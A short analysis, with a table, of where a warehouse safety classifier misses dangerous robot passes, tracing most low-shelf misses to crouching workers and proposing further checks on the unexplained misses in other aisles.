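| | Low-shelf aisles | Other aisles |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous passes | 28 | 56 |
| Missed by the classifier | 26 | 14 |
| Share missed | 93% | 25% |

If the classifier had kept its 25% miss rate from the other aisles, it would have missed 7 dangerous passes in the low-shelf aisles instead of 26. About 19 of the 40 violations therefore come from something particular to those aisles, and the video shows a crouching worker in nearly all of them. This is strong evidence of a blind spot, and the obvious remedy is to add clips of crouching workers to the training data.

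The 14 misses in the other aisles have no visible pattern. Before treating them as noise, the operators should compare the robot's loads on those passes with its loads on the passes the classifier caught, and have independent reviewers relabel the nearest training clips.
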